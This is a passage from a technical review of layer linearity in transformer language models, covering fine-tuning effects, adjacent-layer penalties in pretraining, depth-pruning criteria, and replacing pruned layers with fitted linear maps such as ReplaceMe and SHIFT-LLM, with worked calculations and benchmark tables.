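| OPT-1.3B | 0.382 ± 0.004 | 0.062 ± 0.007 | 0.055 ± 0.021 | 0.088 ± 0.010 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.356 ± 0.005 | 0.054 ± 0.003 | 0.061 ± 0.025 | 0.066 ± 0.029 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.051 ± 0.024 | 0.194 ± 0.027 | 0.141 ± 0.006 | 0.081 ± 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.048 ± 0.016 | 0.092 ± 0.013 | 0.085 ± 0.021 | 0.004 ± 0.003 |
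| GPT-2 Large | 0.023 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.008 | 0.049 ± 0.003 | 0.025 ± 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.037 ± 0.007 | 0.038 ± 0.008 | 0.040 ± 0.007 | 0.028 ± 0.019 |

All 28 changes are positive, with a median of about 0.06. They range from 0.004 for GPT-2 on CB to 0.382 for OPT-1.3B on BoolQ. A few of the CB results are hard to distinguish from no change, but changes this consistent in sign are unlikely to be due to chance. The three largest increases are for OPT models on BoolQ, while the GPT-2 models gained less than 0.05 on the same task, so the size of the effect depends on the combination of model and task.

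These scores exclude the copied input and the pretraining curve includes it, so update linearity could have risen in both phases. The increases would also hardly be visible in the ordinary score. With an update share of 0.02, an increase of 0.06 in update linearity raises the ordinary score by only 0.0012, and a slight growth of the updates would cancel this.

Update linearity can increase even when a layer does as much nonlinear processing as before. Suppose a layer has an update linearity of 0.30 and an update share of 0.02. Fine-tuning then adds a component of the same squared size that a matrix can compute from the input, such as a signal for "yes" or "no", and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. Half of the update is now perfectly linear and the other half is 30% linear, so update linearity rises to 0.65. The share doubles to 0.04. The unexplained part of the output is 0.70 × 0.02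 = 0.014 before and 0.35 × 0.04 = 0.014 after, so the ordinary score remains 0.986. An increase as large as OPT's on BoolQ could arise this way, which is another reason to report the share.

### Which text the fine-tuned models read

The paper doesn't say which text was used to measure the models before and after fine-tuning. The README for its code includes a function that loads English Wikipedia text and describes this as the dataset from the paper, but doesn't connect it with a particular experiment.

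If the original models had been run on Wikipedia text and the fine-tuned ones on task examples, the comparison would mix the effect of different weights with the effect of different text. Task text is less varied. For instance, every BoolQ example has the labels "question:" and "passage:" in the same arrangement. A single matrix may fit this narrower range of inputs better even if the model is the same. The number of tokens could also differ, which would change the amount of overfitting.

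The attention-head study gives some evidence that the choice of text matters. Linear maps from five heads predicted keys with an average R² of 0.76 on general web text and often above 0.85 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Maps fitted on one kind of text may also work poorly on another. Llama 3.1 8B solved 58% of the programming problems in HumanEval with its keys and values intact. With half of them reconstructed, it solved 40% using maps fitted on HumanEval and 13% using maps fitted on psychology questions. These results concern heads, not layers, but a matrix fitted to a layer's hidden states can depend on the text in the same way.

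In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linear errors tended to be smaller on tokens that carry more context, so a model's linearity score could also depend on the proportion of such tokens in the text used to measure it.

If the original and fine-tuned models are both measured on the same task text, the text's narrowness would affect both scores and wouldn't by itself produce an increase. But the result might apply only to that task, since a fine-tuned model could have become more linear on BoolQ and stayed the same on Wikipedia. Running both models on both kinds of text, with equal numbers of tokens, would test this. If update linearity rose on both, fine-tuning would have changed the layers' behaviour in general.

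### Pulling adjacent layers together during pretraining

Training a model with a deliberate change to its hidden states is a more direct approach than watching linearity change. Razzhigaev and colleagues pretrained small models with the Mistral architecture, one with 150 million parameters and one with 650 million, on two collections of simple synthetic text, TinyStories and Tiny-textbooks. In some runs, they added a penalty for differences between the hidden states of adjacent layers. With *hₗ* for a token's hidden state after layer *l*, the two versions were

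$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}}=\lambda\sum_l\lVert h_l-h_{l-1}\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\cos}=\lambda\sum_l\big(1-\cos(h_l,h_{l-1})\big)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The MSE (mean squared error) version penalises long updates. The cosine version penalises changes of direction and ignores changes of length.

The researchers tested the models on SuperGLUE tasks. They also had the models complete stories, which GPT-4 graded for grammar, creativity, consistency and plot. The table shows the averages.

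| Model and penalty | SuperGLUE mean | Story grade |
|---|---|---|
| 650M, none | 43.33 | 5.39 |
| 650M, cosine (λ = 0.5) | 46.06 | 6.08 |
| 150M, none | 41.10 | 4.86 |
| 150M, MSE (λ = 0.5) | 41.64 | 5.14 |
| 150M, MSE (λ = 2.0) | 40.64 | 5.17 |
| 150M, cosine (λ = 0.5) | 42.78 | 5.44 |

The cosine penalty gave the best average on both tests at both sizes, and it lowered the linearity score at every layer. The paper's introduction presents lower linearity as the purpose of the penalty, but a later passage calls it contradictory. It does look paradoxical, because making adjacent hidden states more alike should make it easier to predict one from the other.

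A short calculation makes the paradox precise. Multiplying every hidden state by one fixed number is a linear map, so the best matrix can't do worse than the best such number. With X̃ and Ỹ again for the centred and normalised hidden states before and after the layer, this gives

$$\text{score}\ge\langle\tilde X,\tilde Y\rangle^2$$

The expression in brackets is a cosine computed over all tokens at once. If it is 0.995, the ordinary linearity score is at least 0.99, so a penalty that raised this cosine would raise a lower bound on the score.

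But the penalty's cosine uses hidden states without subtracting their average, so a long vector shared by every token can bring all the cosines close to 1. In the earlier example, the hidden states are (100, 1) and (100, −1), and a layer adds (0, 1) or (0, −1) at random. The cosine between a token's input and output is above 0.9999, yet the linearity score is 0.5. A model could reduce its penalty by adding such a shared vector early on, while its layers stay mostly free to change the parts of the hidden states that differ between tokens.

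The penalty also treats each token separately and ignores length, so it can be zero even when a layer is clearly nonlinear. Suppose a layer triples the hidden states of half the tokens, chosen at random, and leaves the others alone. No direction changes, so every cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. The best-fitting matrix doubles every hidden state, which gives a linearity score of 0.8 and an update linearity of 0.5.

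The caption of the relevant plot doesn't specify which linearity score fell, but according to the paper's conclusion, the penalty reduced linearity without the residual component, which would be update linearity. If so, there is no contradiction, because smaller updates don't have to be more linear.

Razzhigaev and colleagues guess that the model compensates for the greater similarity between layers by "amplifying non-linear processing capabilities in the residual stream", but say this needs further investigation. A simpler possibility is that the model drops linear work it can do elsewhere. The next layer begins by multiplying its (normalised) input by matrices, so it can often perform a linear step itself, and the penalty encourages the model to leave such steps out of the update. Suppose an update has a linear part of squared size 6 and a nonlinear part of squared size 4, which makes it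 60% linear. If training halves the linear part to 3, update linearity falls to 3/7, or 43%, although the nonlinear part hasn't grown.

Reporting the update share would help distinguish these explanations. If the nonlinear part of the update grew relative to the hidden state, the unexplained share of the layer's output would rise and the ordinary score would fall. If only the linear part of the update shrank, the ordinary score would barely change.

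A similar weakness may explain why the MSE penalty helped less on the benchmarks. The penalty depends on the length of the updates, but a Mistral model normalises the hidden state before each sublayer and before the final prediction. If all the hidden states and updates became ten times shorter, the predictions would hardly change, but the penalty would be a hundred times smaller. The model could thus remove much of the MSE penalty by rescaling, which would not affect the cosine penalty.

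### How strong the benchmark gains are

The SuperGLUE averages are weak evidence that the cosine penalty makes better models. BoolQ contributes a third of the 650M model's total gain, rising from 48.5% to 57.5%. But the answer to about 62% of BoolQ questions is "yes", so always answering "yes" would beat both results. The gain may only mean that the model answers "yes" more often. The 150M model's MultiRC results have the same problem. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 54.5%, but rejecting every proposed answer would score about 57%.

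Several of the other tasks have very few test examples. CB has 56, and the 650M model got 24 right without the penalty and 23 with it. On COPA, a 100-question test of cause and effect, its score rose from 56 to 61 with the penalty, a rise of about one standard error. The average also counts CB and the reading task ReCoRD twice, once for each metric.

XStoryCloze, in which a model picks the right ending for a story, is more informative because it is larger and the models score above the 50% expected from guessing. The cosine penalty raised accuracy from 61.8% to 64.4% in the 650M model and from 59.9% to 61.4% in the 150M model. Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for this task on the hidden states of each layer of the 650M model, and the classifiers did better when the model had been trained with the penalty.

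The story grades are the strongest result. They improved on all four criteria at both sizes, and the 150M model with the cosine penalty averaged slightly higher than the 650M model without one. However, the models learned from stories like these, so the result may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. The paper reports no repeated pretraining runs with different seeds, so we can't tell how much of the difference is luck.

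Even if the gains are real, lower linearity may not be the cause. The penalty could instead help by keeping hidden states in a similar form across layers, with lower linearity as a side effect. The fine-tuning results don't suggest that less linear layers are better in general, since update linearity rose as the models learned their tasks. The two MSE runs improved the story grade by about 0.3, so their linearity scores could provide a first check, but the paper doesn't report them.

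## Choosing layers to remove

Depth pruning makes a model smaller and faster by deleting whole layers, often about a quarter of them. The hidden states that would have entered a deleted layer go straight into the next one, so deletion replaces the layer with the identity matrix. A high linearity score only means that some matrix approximates the layer well, and that matrix need not be the identity.

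A layer that rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees would have a linearity score of 1, because a rotation is a linear map. But deleting that layer would leave each hidden state at a right angle to the one the next layer was trained to process.

### Near-identity and near-linear layers

Deleting a layer causes an error equal to its update share, and replacing it with the best linear map causes an error of 1 minus the linearity score. Both errors are measured as shares of the output's variance. For the rotation, deletion gives an error of 2 and the linear map gives an error of 0.

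Ranking layers by linearity can therefore pick the wrong one to delete. Suppose one layer has an update share of 0.02 and a completely unpredictable update, which gives a linearity score of 0.98. Another has an update share of 0.40 and an update linearity of 0.975, which gives a score of 0.99. The second layer is more linear, but deleting it causes 20 times as much error as deleting the first.

Deletion also removes the layer's average update. The update share leaves this out because of centring, but later layers may depend on it.

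In real models, the rankings of layers by highest linearity score and by smallest update share probably agree fairly often, because a layer with a small update share must have a high score. If every layer had the same update linearity, the most linear layer would also have the smallest update share. This may be why Razzhigaev and colleagues could delete a few of the most linear layers without much damage.

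### What the criteria measure and cost

Most pruning methods measure how much a layer changes the direction of the hidden state. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced Block Influence (BI). With *x* for a token's hidden state before the layer and *y* for the one after it:

$$\mathrm{BI}=1-\text{average over tokens of }\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

They delete the layers with the lowest BI. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a run of consecutive layers instead. They compare the hidden state *x* that enters the run with the hidden state *y* that leaves it, using the angle between them:

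$$d=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

They compute this only for the last token of each text, since no other token's hidden state depends on the whole text. The 90-degree rotation has a BI of 1 and an angular distance of 0.5, so someone using either measure would keep it. Measuring a whole run of layers can give a different result from measuring each layer separately. For example, four such rotations in a row return every hidden state to its starting value, so one could delete all four together but not any one alone.

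If an update is perpendicular to the input and a fifth as long, BI is 0.019, about half the (uncentred) update share. BI ignores changes of length. A layer that doubles every hidden state has a BI of 0, yet deleting it would double the size of later layers' updates relative to the stream. BI also uses uncentred hidden states, so a long shared vector can keep it low, as with the cosine penalty in pretraining. But BI weights every token equally, so a single first token with massive activations can't dominate it the way it can the linearity score.

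*Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the dot product and the ordinary distance are both biased by depth, since deeper layers have larger dot products and earlier layers have smaller distances. The cosine avoids this bias by dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths.

The most direct way to judge a layer is to delete it, run the model and measure the loss. This takes one run over the calibration text per layer. Deleting layers one at a time and remeasuring the remaining layers after each deletion takes more runs. Trying every combination is impractical because there are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight layers out of 32.

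| Criterion | Layers it removes | Work for a 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse order | The deepest | None |
| Weight magnitude | Those with the smallest weights | Reading the weights |
| BI | Those that change directions least | One run of the text |
| Linearity score | Those that a matrix fits best | One run and 32 least-squares fits |
| Taylor | Those with the smallest estimated effect on the loss | One run and one gradient computation |
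| Measured loss | Those whose deletion raises the loss least | 32 runs, or 228 to remove eight layers step by step |

The linearity score takes little compute. At a width of 4,096, collecting the sums for the fit takes about 15% as many multiplications as running the layer. But the fit needs far more tokens than there are coordinates, whereas BI needs only enough for a stable average.

### Multiple-choice results from 2024

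Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models, without retraining them. The table shows the scores before and after.

| Model | MMLU | XSum | Average of 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 | 47.8 → 41.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 | 55.1 → 50.5 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 | 57.7 → 49.1 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 | 62.3 → 54.4 |

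(For Llama 2 13B, the paper's introduction gives the MMLU score after pruning as 52.2, not 54.7.) The averages are 85 to 92% of the original performance, which Men and colleagues summarise as about 90%.

That percentage overstates how much ability the pruned models kept, because guessing also earns points. Random answers would retain 55% of Llama 2 7B's MMLU score. On two of the 13 benchmarks, a three-way inference task and a two-way pronoun task, the full model scores 33% and 50%, the same as guessing, so it had no above-chance performance to lose. XSum is the only benchmark in the table that requires the model to write, in this case a one-sentence summary of a news article, and both 7B models lost almost all of their score on it.

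Perplexity also shows damage that doesn't appear in MMLU scores. In a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, removing nine of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4.

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. After deleting layers, they "healed" each model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after they had removed 45 to 55% of the layers for Llama 2, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for Qwen. The loss on web text instead grew steadily with every layer removed.

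One argument for why deletion works is that if a run of layers changes the hidden state only slightly, the next layer receives nearly the same input when the run is removed. This argument requires small updates but not linearity, so it holds equally well if no matrix could predict the updates.

The architecture partly explains why layers change the hidden state's direction so little. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained network the hidden state grows with depth while the updates don't. If each update is perpendicular to the hidden state and as long as the embedding, the 32nd layer has a BI of only 0.015. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also compares models with a null baseline and concludes that the redundancy comes from the architecture rather than a defect of training. A layer with a low BI may therefore still have learned something useful.

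The last layer is an exception to the idea that deep layers are expendable. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its attention sublayer had almost no effect (7.65), while deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the final prediction step.

### Damage to generation and reasoning

Deleting layers harms text generation more than multiple-choice performance, and Men and colleagues guess that this is because errors accumulate. This is plausible. If deletion lowered the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 99%, one-token answers would be only slightly less accurate, but the chance of writing 500 tokens without a mistake would fall from 61% to under 1%.

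Gromov and colleagues found evidence that answer length doesn't fully explain how much pruning lowers accuracy. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers, both on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that requires no writing. MMLU accuracy was robust to pruning even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. But writing out the reasoning had already lowered the full model's MMLU accuracy from about 69% to 43%, so this is a weak test of whether pruning harms long answers.

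Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested the explanation more directly. They gave models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not accumulate. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B clearly lowered accuracy. Removing 25% of the layers reduced average accuracy across three model families to 29%, compared with 10% for guessing a digit. Fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. In a longer solution, a pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Deleting certain layers also led to mismatched brackets in code.

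Which layers are sensitive depends on the model and the task. Deleting one layer could sharply reduce performance on GSM8K or on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, while performance on XSum mostly stayed stable. By contrast, the models that collapsed on XSum in 2024 had lost about a quarter of their layers.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried to repair models with 25% of their layers removed. The unpruned model wrote answers to a set of prompts, and the pruned model trained on these answers. Llama 3.1 8B recovered to 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require writing. Fine-tuning all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems left a large gap too:

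| Model | GSM8K, full model | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the pruned Llama and Qwen models scored 0.9% and 2.1%. The scores in the table are not upper limits. Llama reached 60.1% with lighter fine-tuning on its own answers to more varied prompts, so training only on GSM8K was apparently not the best way to recover GSM8K performance. Much more training might close more of the gap, but a public model with half of Llama 3.1 8B's layers scored only 23.9% on GSM8K after about 94 billion tokens of further training. Shrestha and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because the model's developers removed a larger share of the layers, chose them differently and used other training data and methods. The developers also reported better results after additional stages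 of training.

Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering, can lose their ability after even fewer deletions. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and from s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned for long reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy declined gradually on MMLU, but on AIME24, a set of 30 mathematics competition problems, it was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

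The effect of removing a single layer is less clear. The paper's introduction describes a collapse on AIME24, but its more detailed tests find that Qwen3-8B with one layer removed still improved when it had more tokens to think with. At 8,192 tokens, models with one layer removed solved 48% of the problems in one set of runs and 43% in another, apparently under the same default settings. AIME24 has so few problems that differences of a few points mean little. The evidence on removing two or three layers is more convincing, because accuracy dropped sharply and extra thinking no longer helped much.

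Many of the failures were loops, which Wang and colleagues defined as answers that repeat the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B pruned by BI, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. Fine-tuning almost eliminated these loops but did not restore the reasoning, so repetition can't be the only problem. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports similar repetition at a 20% pruning ratio with methods that choose which layers to skip while the model is running.

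*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* offers a possible explanation for this pattern. In the models it examines, layers in the second half depend little on one another's computations, so skipping one disrupts the others only slightly. But nearly all layers matter for predicting the current token. Deleting one could therefore make many predictions slightly worse, which might not change the answer to an easy multiple-choice question but could harm a long solution, because it needs many good predictions.

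The benefit of pruning is modest by comparison. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, removing 25% of the layers made models about 1.3 times as fast. Removing two layers made them 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast and kept 85 to 90% of their original performance.

### Criteria compared on the same models

In *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 25% of the layers from four models, using six criteria to choose the layers. The table shows the models' average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks without fine-tuning. Random guessing would give about 36%.

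| Criterion | Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 59.9 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| BI | 45.8 | 52.1 | 57.2 | 55.1 |
| Reverse order, keeping the last layer | 43.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 53.5 |
| Weight magnitude (absolute values) | 47.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |
| Weight magnitude (squares) | 43.8 | 43.8 | 36.0 | 35.1 |
| Taylor | 45.9 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
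| Measured loss | 45.7 | 35.9 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

The best criterion differs from model to model. BI is the safest choice, never more than about four points behind the best. Measured loss gives the best result on Llama but reduces Qwen1.5 7B to chance accuracy. This can happen because the criterion tests each layer alone, and if two layers do the same job, the model can work without either one but not without both. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* also criticizes rankings by perplexity because they change with the calibration text.

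Remeasuring after every deletion deals with duplicated layers, but it doesn't always help. Shrestha and colleagues repeatedly deleted the layer whose removal lowered a benchmark score least, then fine-tuned the model. On GSM8K, this retained more of Qwen2.5 7B's original score than BI did (58% against 33%), but less of Llama 3.1 8B's (65% against 76%) and Mistral 7B's (23% against 40%). Evidently, the layers whose removal does the least damage before fine-tuning are not always the best ones to remove if the model will then be fine-tuned.

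Fine-tuning can also matter more than the choice of layers. Gromov and colleagues compared their angular criterion with a simpler method, deleting the deepest layers except the last. The simpler method did much worse before fine-tuning, but afterwards the two were nearly equal on MMLU, BoolQ and web text. The two methods may also remove much the same layers. In one BI ranking from *From LLMs to LRMs*, the eight least important layers are 22 to 29, all in the deeper part of the network.

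Bahri and colleagues also replaced each deleted layer with an affine map fitted to the missing update, which helps to distinguish near-identity layers from near-linear ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 43.3 to 59.1 for the layers chosen by reverse order, but only from 61.2 to 62.2 for those chosen by measured loss. The layers chosen by reverse order therefore did something the model needed, but an affine map could largely supply it, so they were much better candidates for replacement than for deletion. Some of the gain could come from restoring the average update, though, because the affine map includes a constant vector.

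Judging layers by their fit also has limits, as the correction shows. On Vicuna 7B, the correction lowered accuracy from 55.3 to 50.9 for the layers chosen by measured loss, so leaving out the update did less harm than approximating it.

None of these comparisons ranks layers by the linearity score, so the successes of plain deletion provide little evidence that near-linearity makes layers removable. The criteria that worked selected layers for small changes or small losses, and deletion makes no use of a linear relationship. A direct test would be to rank one model's layers by linearity and by update share, then delete those on which the two rankings disagree. If near-linearity matters on its own, highly linear layers with large updates should be safer to delete than their update share suggests.

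## Replacing layers with linear maps and training the replacements

Linear replacement substitutes a fitted matrix for a layer instead of deleting the layer outright. At a hidden-state width of 4,096, a full matrix has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million parameters, while one layer of Mistral 7B has about 218 million (42 million in attention and 176 million in the MLP). Replacing a layer with a matrix therefore removes about 92% of the layer's parameters. Whether the matrix is worth keeping depends on how much better the model works with it than with the layer deleted.

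### From recorded hidden states to a smaller model

One first picks a layer or a run of consecutive layers, usually with a pruning criterion. One then fits a matrix that maps the hidden states before these layers to those after them, as for the linearity score, and replaces the layers with it. Some methods also train the matrix, the remaining layers or both afterward.

A run of layers needs only one matrix. If each replaced layer computes *x*(*I* + *A*) + *b*, where *A* is a fitted matrix and *b* a constant vector, two in a row compute

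$$x(I+A_1)(I+A_2)+b_1(I+A_2)+b_2$$

which is again one matrix and one constant vector. Bahri and colleagues merged eight replacements in Llama 3.1 8B this way. The eight original layers had about 1.74 billion parameters. Latency fell from 58.3 to 44.9 milliseconds, compared with 44.7 for plain deletion, so the matrix costs almost no time.

The matrix can also have far fewer parameters, about 0.5 million, if it is the product of a 4,096 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 4,096 matrix. This works for the correction *A* but not for *I* + *A*, because such a product would keep only 64 directions of the hidden state and erase the rest.

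### Deletion, replacement and distillation in the original experiment

Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers one after another. They compared deleting the layers, replacing them with linear maps, and replacing them with linear maps and then applying layer-wise distillation. During distillation, they mainly trained the linear maps, to reduce the mean squared error between the reduced model's hidden states and the original's at each layer. They used TinyStories both to fit the maps and to distill.

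They then measured perplexity on WikiText, which rose less with replacement and distillation than with deletion alone. They also tested OPT-1.3B on ARC-easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The perplexities and accuracies appear only as plotted curves, so readers can rank the treatments but can't estimate precisely how much each one harms performance.

For a single replaced layer, least squares already minimises the squared error directly after that layer, so distillation cannot reduce this error further on the same text. It can help in two other ways. First, replacing an early layer changes the hidden states that later replacements receive, so their matrices may no longer suit their inputs, and training can adjust them. Second, comparing hidden states further up the network gives more weight to errors that later layers amplify than to errors they dampen.

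Bahri and colleagues tested the effect of changed inputs in Llama 3.1 8B with a quarter of the layers removed. Fitting each matrix only after inserting the earlier ones changed average accuracy by less than half a point, so changed inputs were not a serious problem, at least in that model.

Fitting the replacement matrices on TinyStories probably put them at a disadvantage, because the researchers then tested them on Wikipedia, and simple children's stories contain little of its vocabulary and sentence structure. Deleting layers involves no fitting, so it doesn't have this disadvantage.

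### Merging the matrix into the layer before the gap

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, fill the gap without adding any parameters. They delete the run of layers whose input and output hidden states point in the most similar directions, and then adjust the layer just before it. Let *M* hold the outputs of that layer's MLP, *H* the hidden states to which the layer adds them, and *L* the hidden states that left the last deleted layer in the original model. The least-squares version chooses the matrix *T* that solves

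$$\min_T\lVert MT+H-L\rVert_F^2$$

Setting *T* to the identity matrix gives plain deletion, since *M* + *H* is what the layer already passes on. The MLP's last step multiplies its activations *Z* by a matrix *W*, called the down-projection, so *M* = *ZW* and

$$MT=(ZW)T=Z(WT)$$

The product *WT* has the same size as *W* and can replace it. A matrix that acts on the whole hidden state can't be merged into the down-projection this way, because the skip connection carries *H* past the MLP.

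The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 25% compression and no further training. Accuracy is averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, on which guessing would give about 37.5%. Perplexity is measured on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| What fills the gap | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original layers | 70% | 3.1 |
| Nothing | 58% | 2,217 |
| Rotation or reflection of the MLP output | 60% | 701 |
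| A separate scale for each coordinate | 62% | 89 |
| Any matrix, least squares | 62% | 21 |
| Any matrix, cosine distance | 63% | 16 |
| Any matrix on the whole hidden state, cosine distance | 64% | 13 |

Restricting the linear map to rotations and reflections, as Procrustes similarity does, recovers little. Merging does slightly worse than using a separate matrix that acts on the whole hidden state.

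The version with cosine distance has no exact solution, so Shopkhoev and colleagues train the matrix by gradient descent, starting from the identity. For each token, with *m*, *h* and *l* for its rows of *M*, *H* and *L*, they reduce

$$1-\cos(mT,\;l-h)$$

This objective does not constrain the scale of *T*. If *T* became ten times larger, every cosine would stay the same, but the layer would add vectors ten times as long to the residual stream. The scale therefore depends on the starting point and the optimiser. An alternative that compares *mT* + *h* with *l* does constrain the scale, but it gave worse perplexities (16.6 instead of 15.9 for Llama 3 8B, and 10.6 instead of 7.9 for Qwen2.5 7B), so the identity is evidently a good starting point.

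Minimising squared error instead of cosine distance with the same optimiser gave a perplexity of 20.6, close to the 21.2 of the exact least-squares solution, so gradient training doesn't explain why cosine distance beats least squares. A likelier reason is that tokens with massive activations dominate the squared error but not the cosine distance. Fitting by least squares without those tokens would test this.

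The amount of calibration text matters less than Shopkhoev and colleagues suggest. They estimate that a reliable fit takes about *d*² tokens, or 16.8 million, because the matrix has *d*² entries. But overfitting depends on *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens, and this ratio is only 0.004 for their smallest sample, 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. With cosine distance, perplexity did fall from 25.0 to 15.9 when they used 8,000 texts instead of 1,000, but accuracy didn't change. Training makes ten passes over the data, so eight times as much text also means eight times as many training steps, which could account for much of the gain.

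The type of text makes a clearer difference. With the same number of texts, calibrating on plain web pages gave 58% accuracy and a perplexity of 25, while calibrating on instructions and answers gave 63% and 16. Llama 3 8B Instruct is instruction-tuned, so instructions and answers are closer to what it normally processes.

The matrix can't make up for removing many layers. In another series of tests, average accuracy with the matrix was 64.6% at 12.5% compression, 60.7% at 25%, 51.0% at 37.5% and 38.6% at 50%. Deleting the layers without replacing them gave 59.9%, 50.4%, 41.0% and 30.4% at the same levels. (These values don't quite match the table above, although Shopkhoev and colleagues list the same benchmarks for both.) Larger models tolerate more compression. At 25%, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 kept 88% of its original accuracy and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept 97%.

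In one comparison on Llama 2 7B, a nonlinear replacement did about as well as linear ones. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* describes a method that replaces the removed layers with a feed-forward network or a single transformer layer, trained on 30,000 samples of text. With a quarter of the model removed, this method averaged 41.6% on ten benchmarks. The merged matrix averaged 41.9% when fitted by cosine distance and 40.7% when fitted by least squares, and the full model averaged 45.3%. Shopkhoev and colleagues took the 41.6% from the earlier publication instead of rerunning the method, so differences this small mean little.

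They also trained the matrix further in Llama 2 7B, on general web text. This reduced perplexity from 22.4 to 5.4, compared with 3.4 for the original model. Training all 6.3 billion remaining parameters on the same number of texts gave only a slightly lower perplexity, 4.9. The matrix had the same form before and after training, so most of the initial rise in perplexity came from choosing it to reproduce hidden states rather than to predict text, and not from the limits of linear maps.

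### Estimating only the missing update

SHIFT-LLM (August 2026) is the affine correction that Bahri and colleagues tested with six pruning criteria. It keeps the residual connection and fits a separate *A* and *b* for each deleted layer by ridge regression, so the deleted layers need not be consecutive. *A* has rank 64 by default, and full-rank matrices did no better on Qwen2 1.5B.

Bahri and colleagues compared this correction with a "generic" affine map fitted to the layer's whole output. Both can represent exactly the same maps, but for layers chosen by BI in Qwen2 1.5B, average accuracy was 46.9% with the correction and 37.0%, close to guessing, with the generic map. Deleting the layers without a replacement gave 45.8%.

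Bahri and colleagues conclude that keeping the identity path gives the fit a better "inductive bias", meaning a better default when the data don't fully determine the fit. Ordinary least squares would give both versions the same predictions, so that default must come from the reduced rank or from the ridge penalty, which shrinks the correction towards no change and the generic map towards a constant output. If they also reduced the generic map to rank 64, it would have discarded most of the hidden state. Keeping the identity path is good practice when the fit uses a penalty or a reduced rank, but the result isn't evidence that updates are easier to predict linearly than outputs.

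The correction also helps on running text. Bahri and colleagues fitted it to web pages and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, again with 25% of the layers removed. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity dropped from 162 to 34 when the removed layers were chosen by BI, and from 1,179 to 51 when they were the deepest ones except the last. But for Vicuna 7B with the deepest layers removed, it rose from 44 to 71.

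They then ran ReplaceMe's least-squares version with the same 256 calibration samples. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks at 25% pruning, where guessing would score about 36%. "Reverse" means removing the deepest layers except the last.

| Model and criterion | Deletion | ReplaceMe | SHIFT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, BI | 45.8 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, reverse | 43.7 | 44.3 | 45.7 |
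| Qwen1.5 7B, BI | 52.1 | 50.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, reverse | 49.3 | 53.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BI | 57.2 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse | 43.3 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, BI | 55.1 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, reverse | 53.5 | 46.4 | 53.0 |

SHIFT-LLM outperforms ReplaceMe in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, but the conditions favoured it. ReplaceMe works better with cosine distance, instruction data and thousands of samples, and it had none of these here. SHIFT-LLM also adds a constant vector and some parameters, while ReplaceMe adds nothing. The results show that SHIFT-LLM is the safer choice with little data, but not which method is better when each has the data and settings that suit it.

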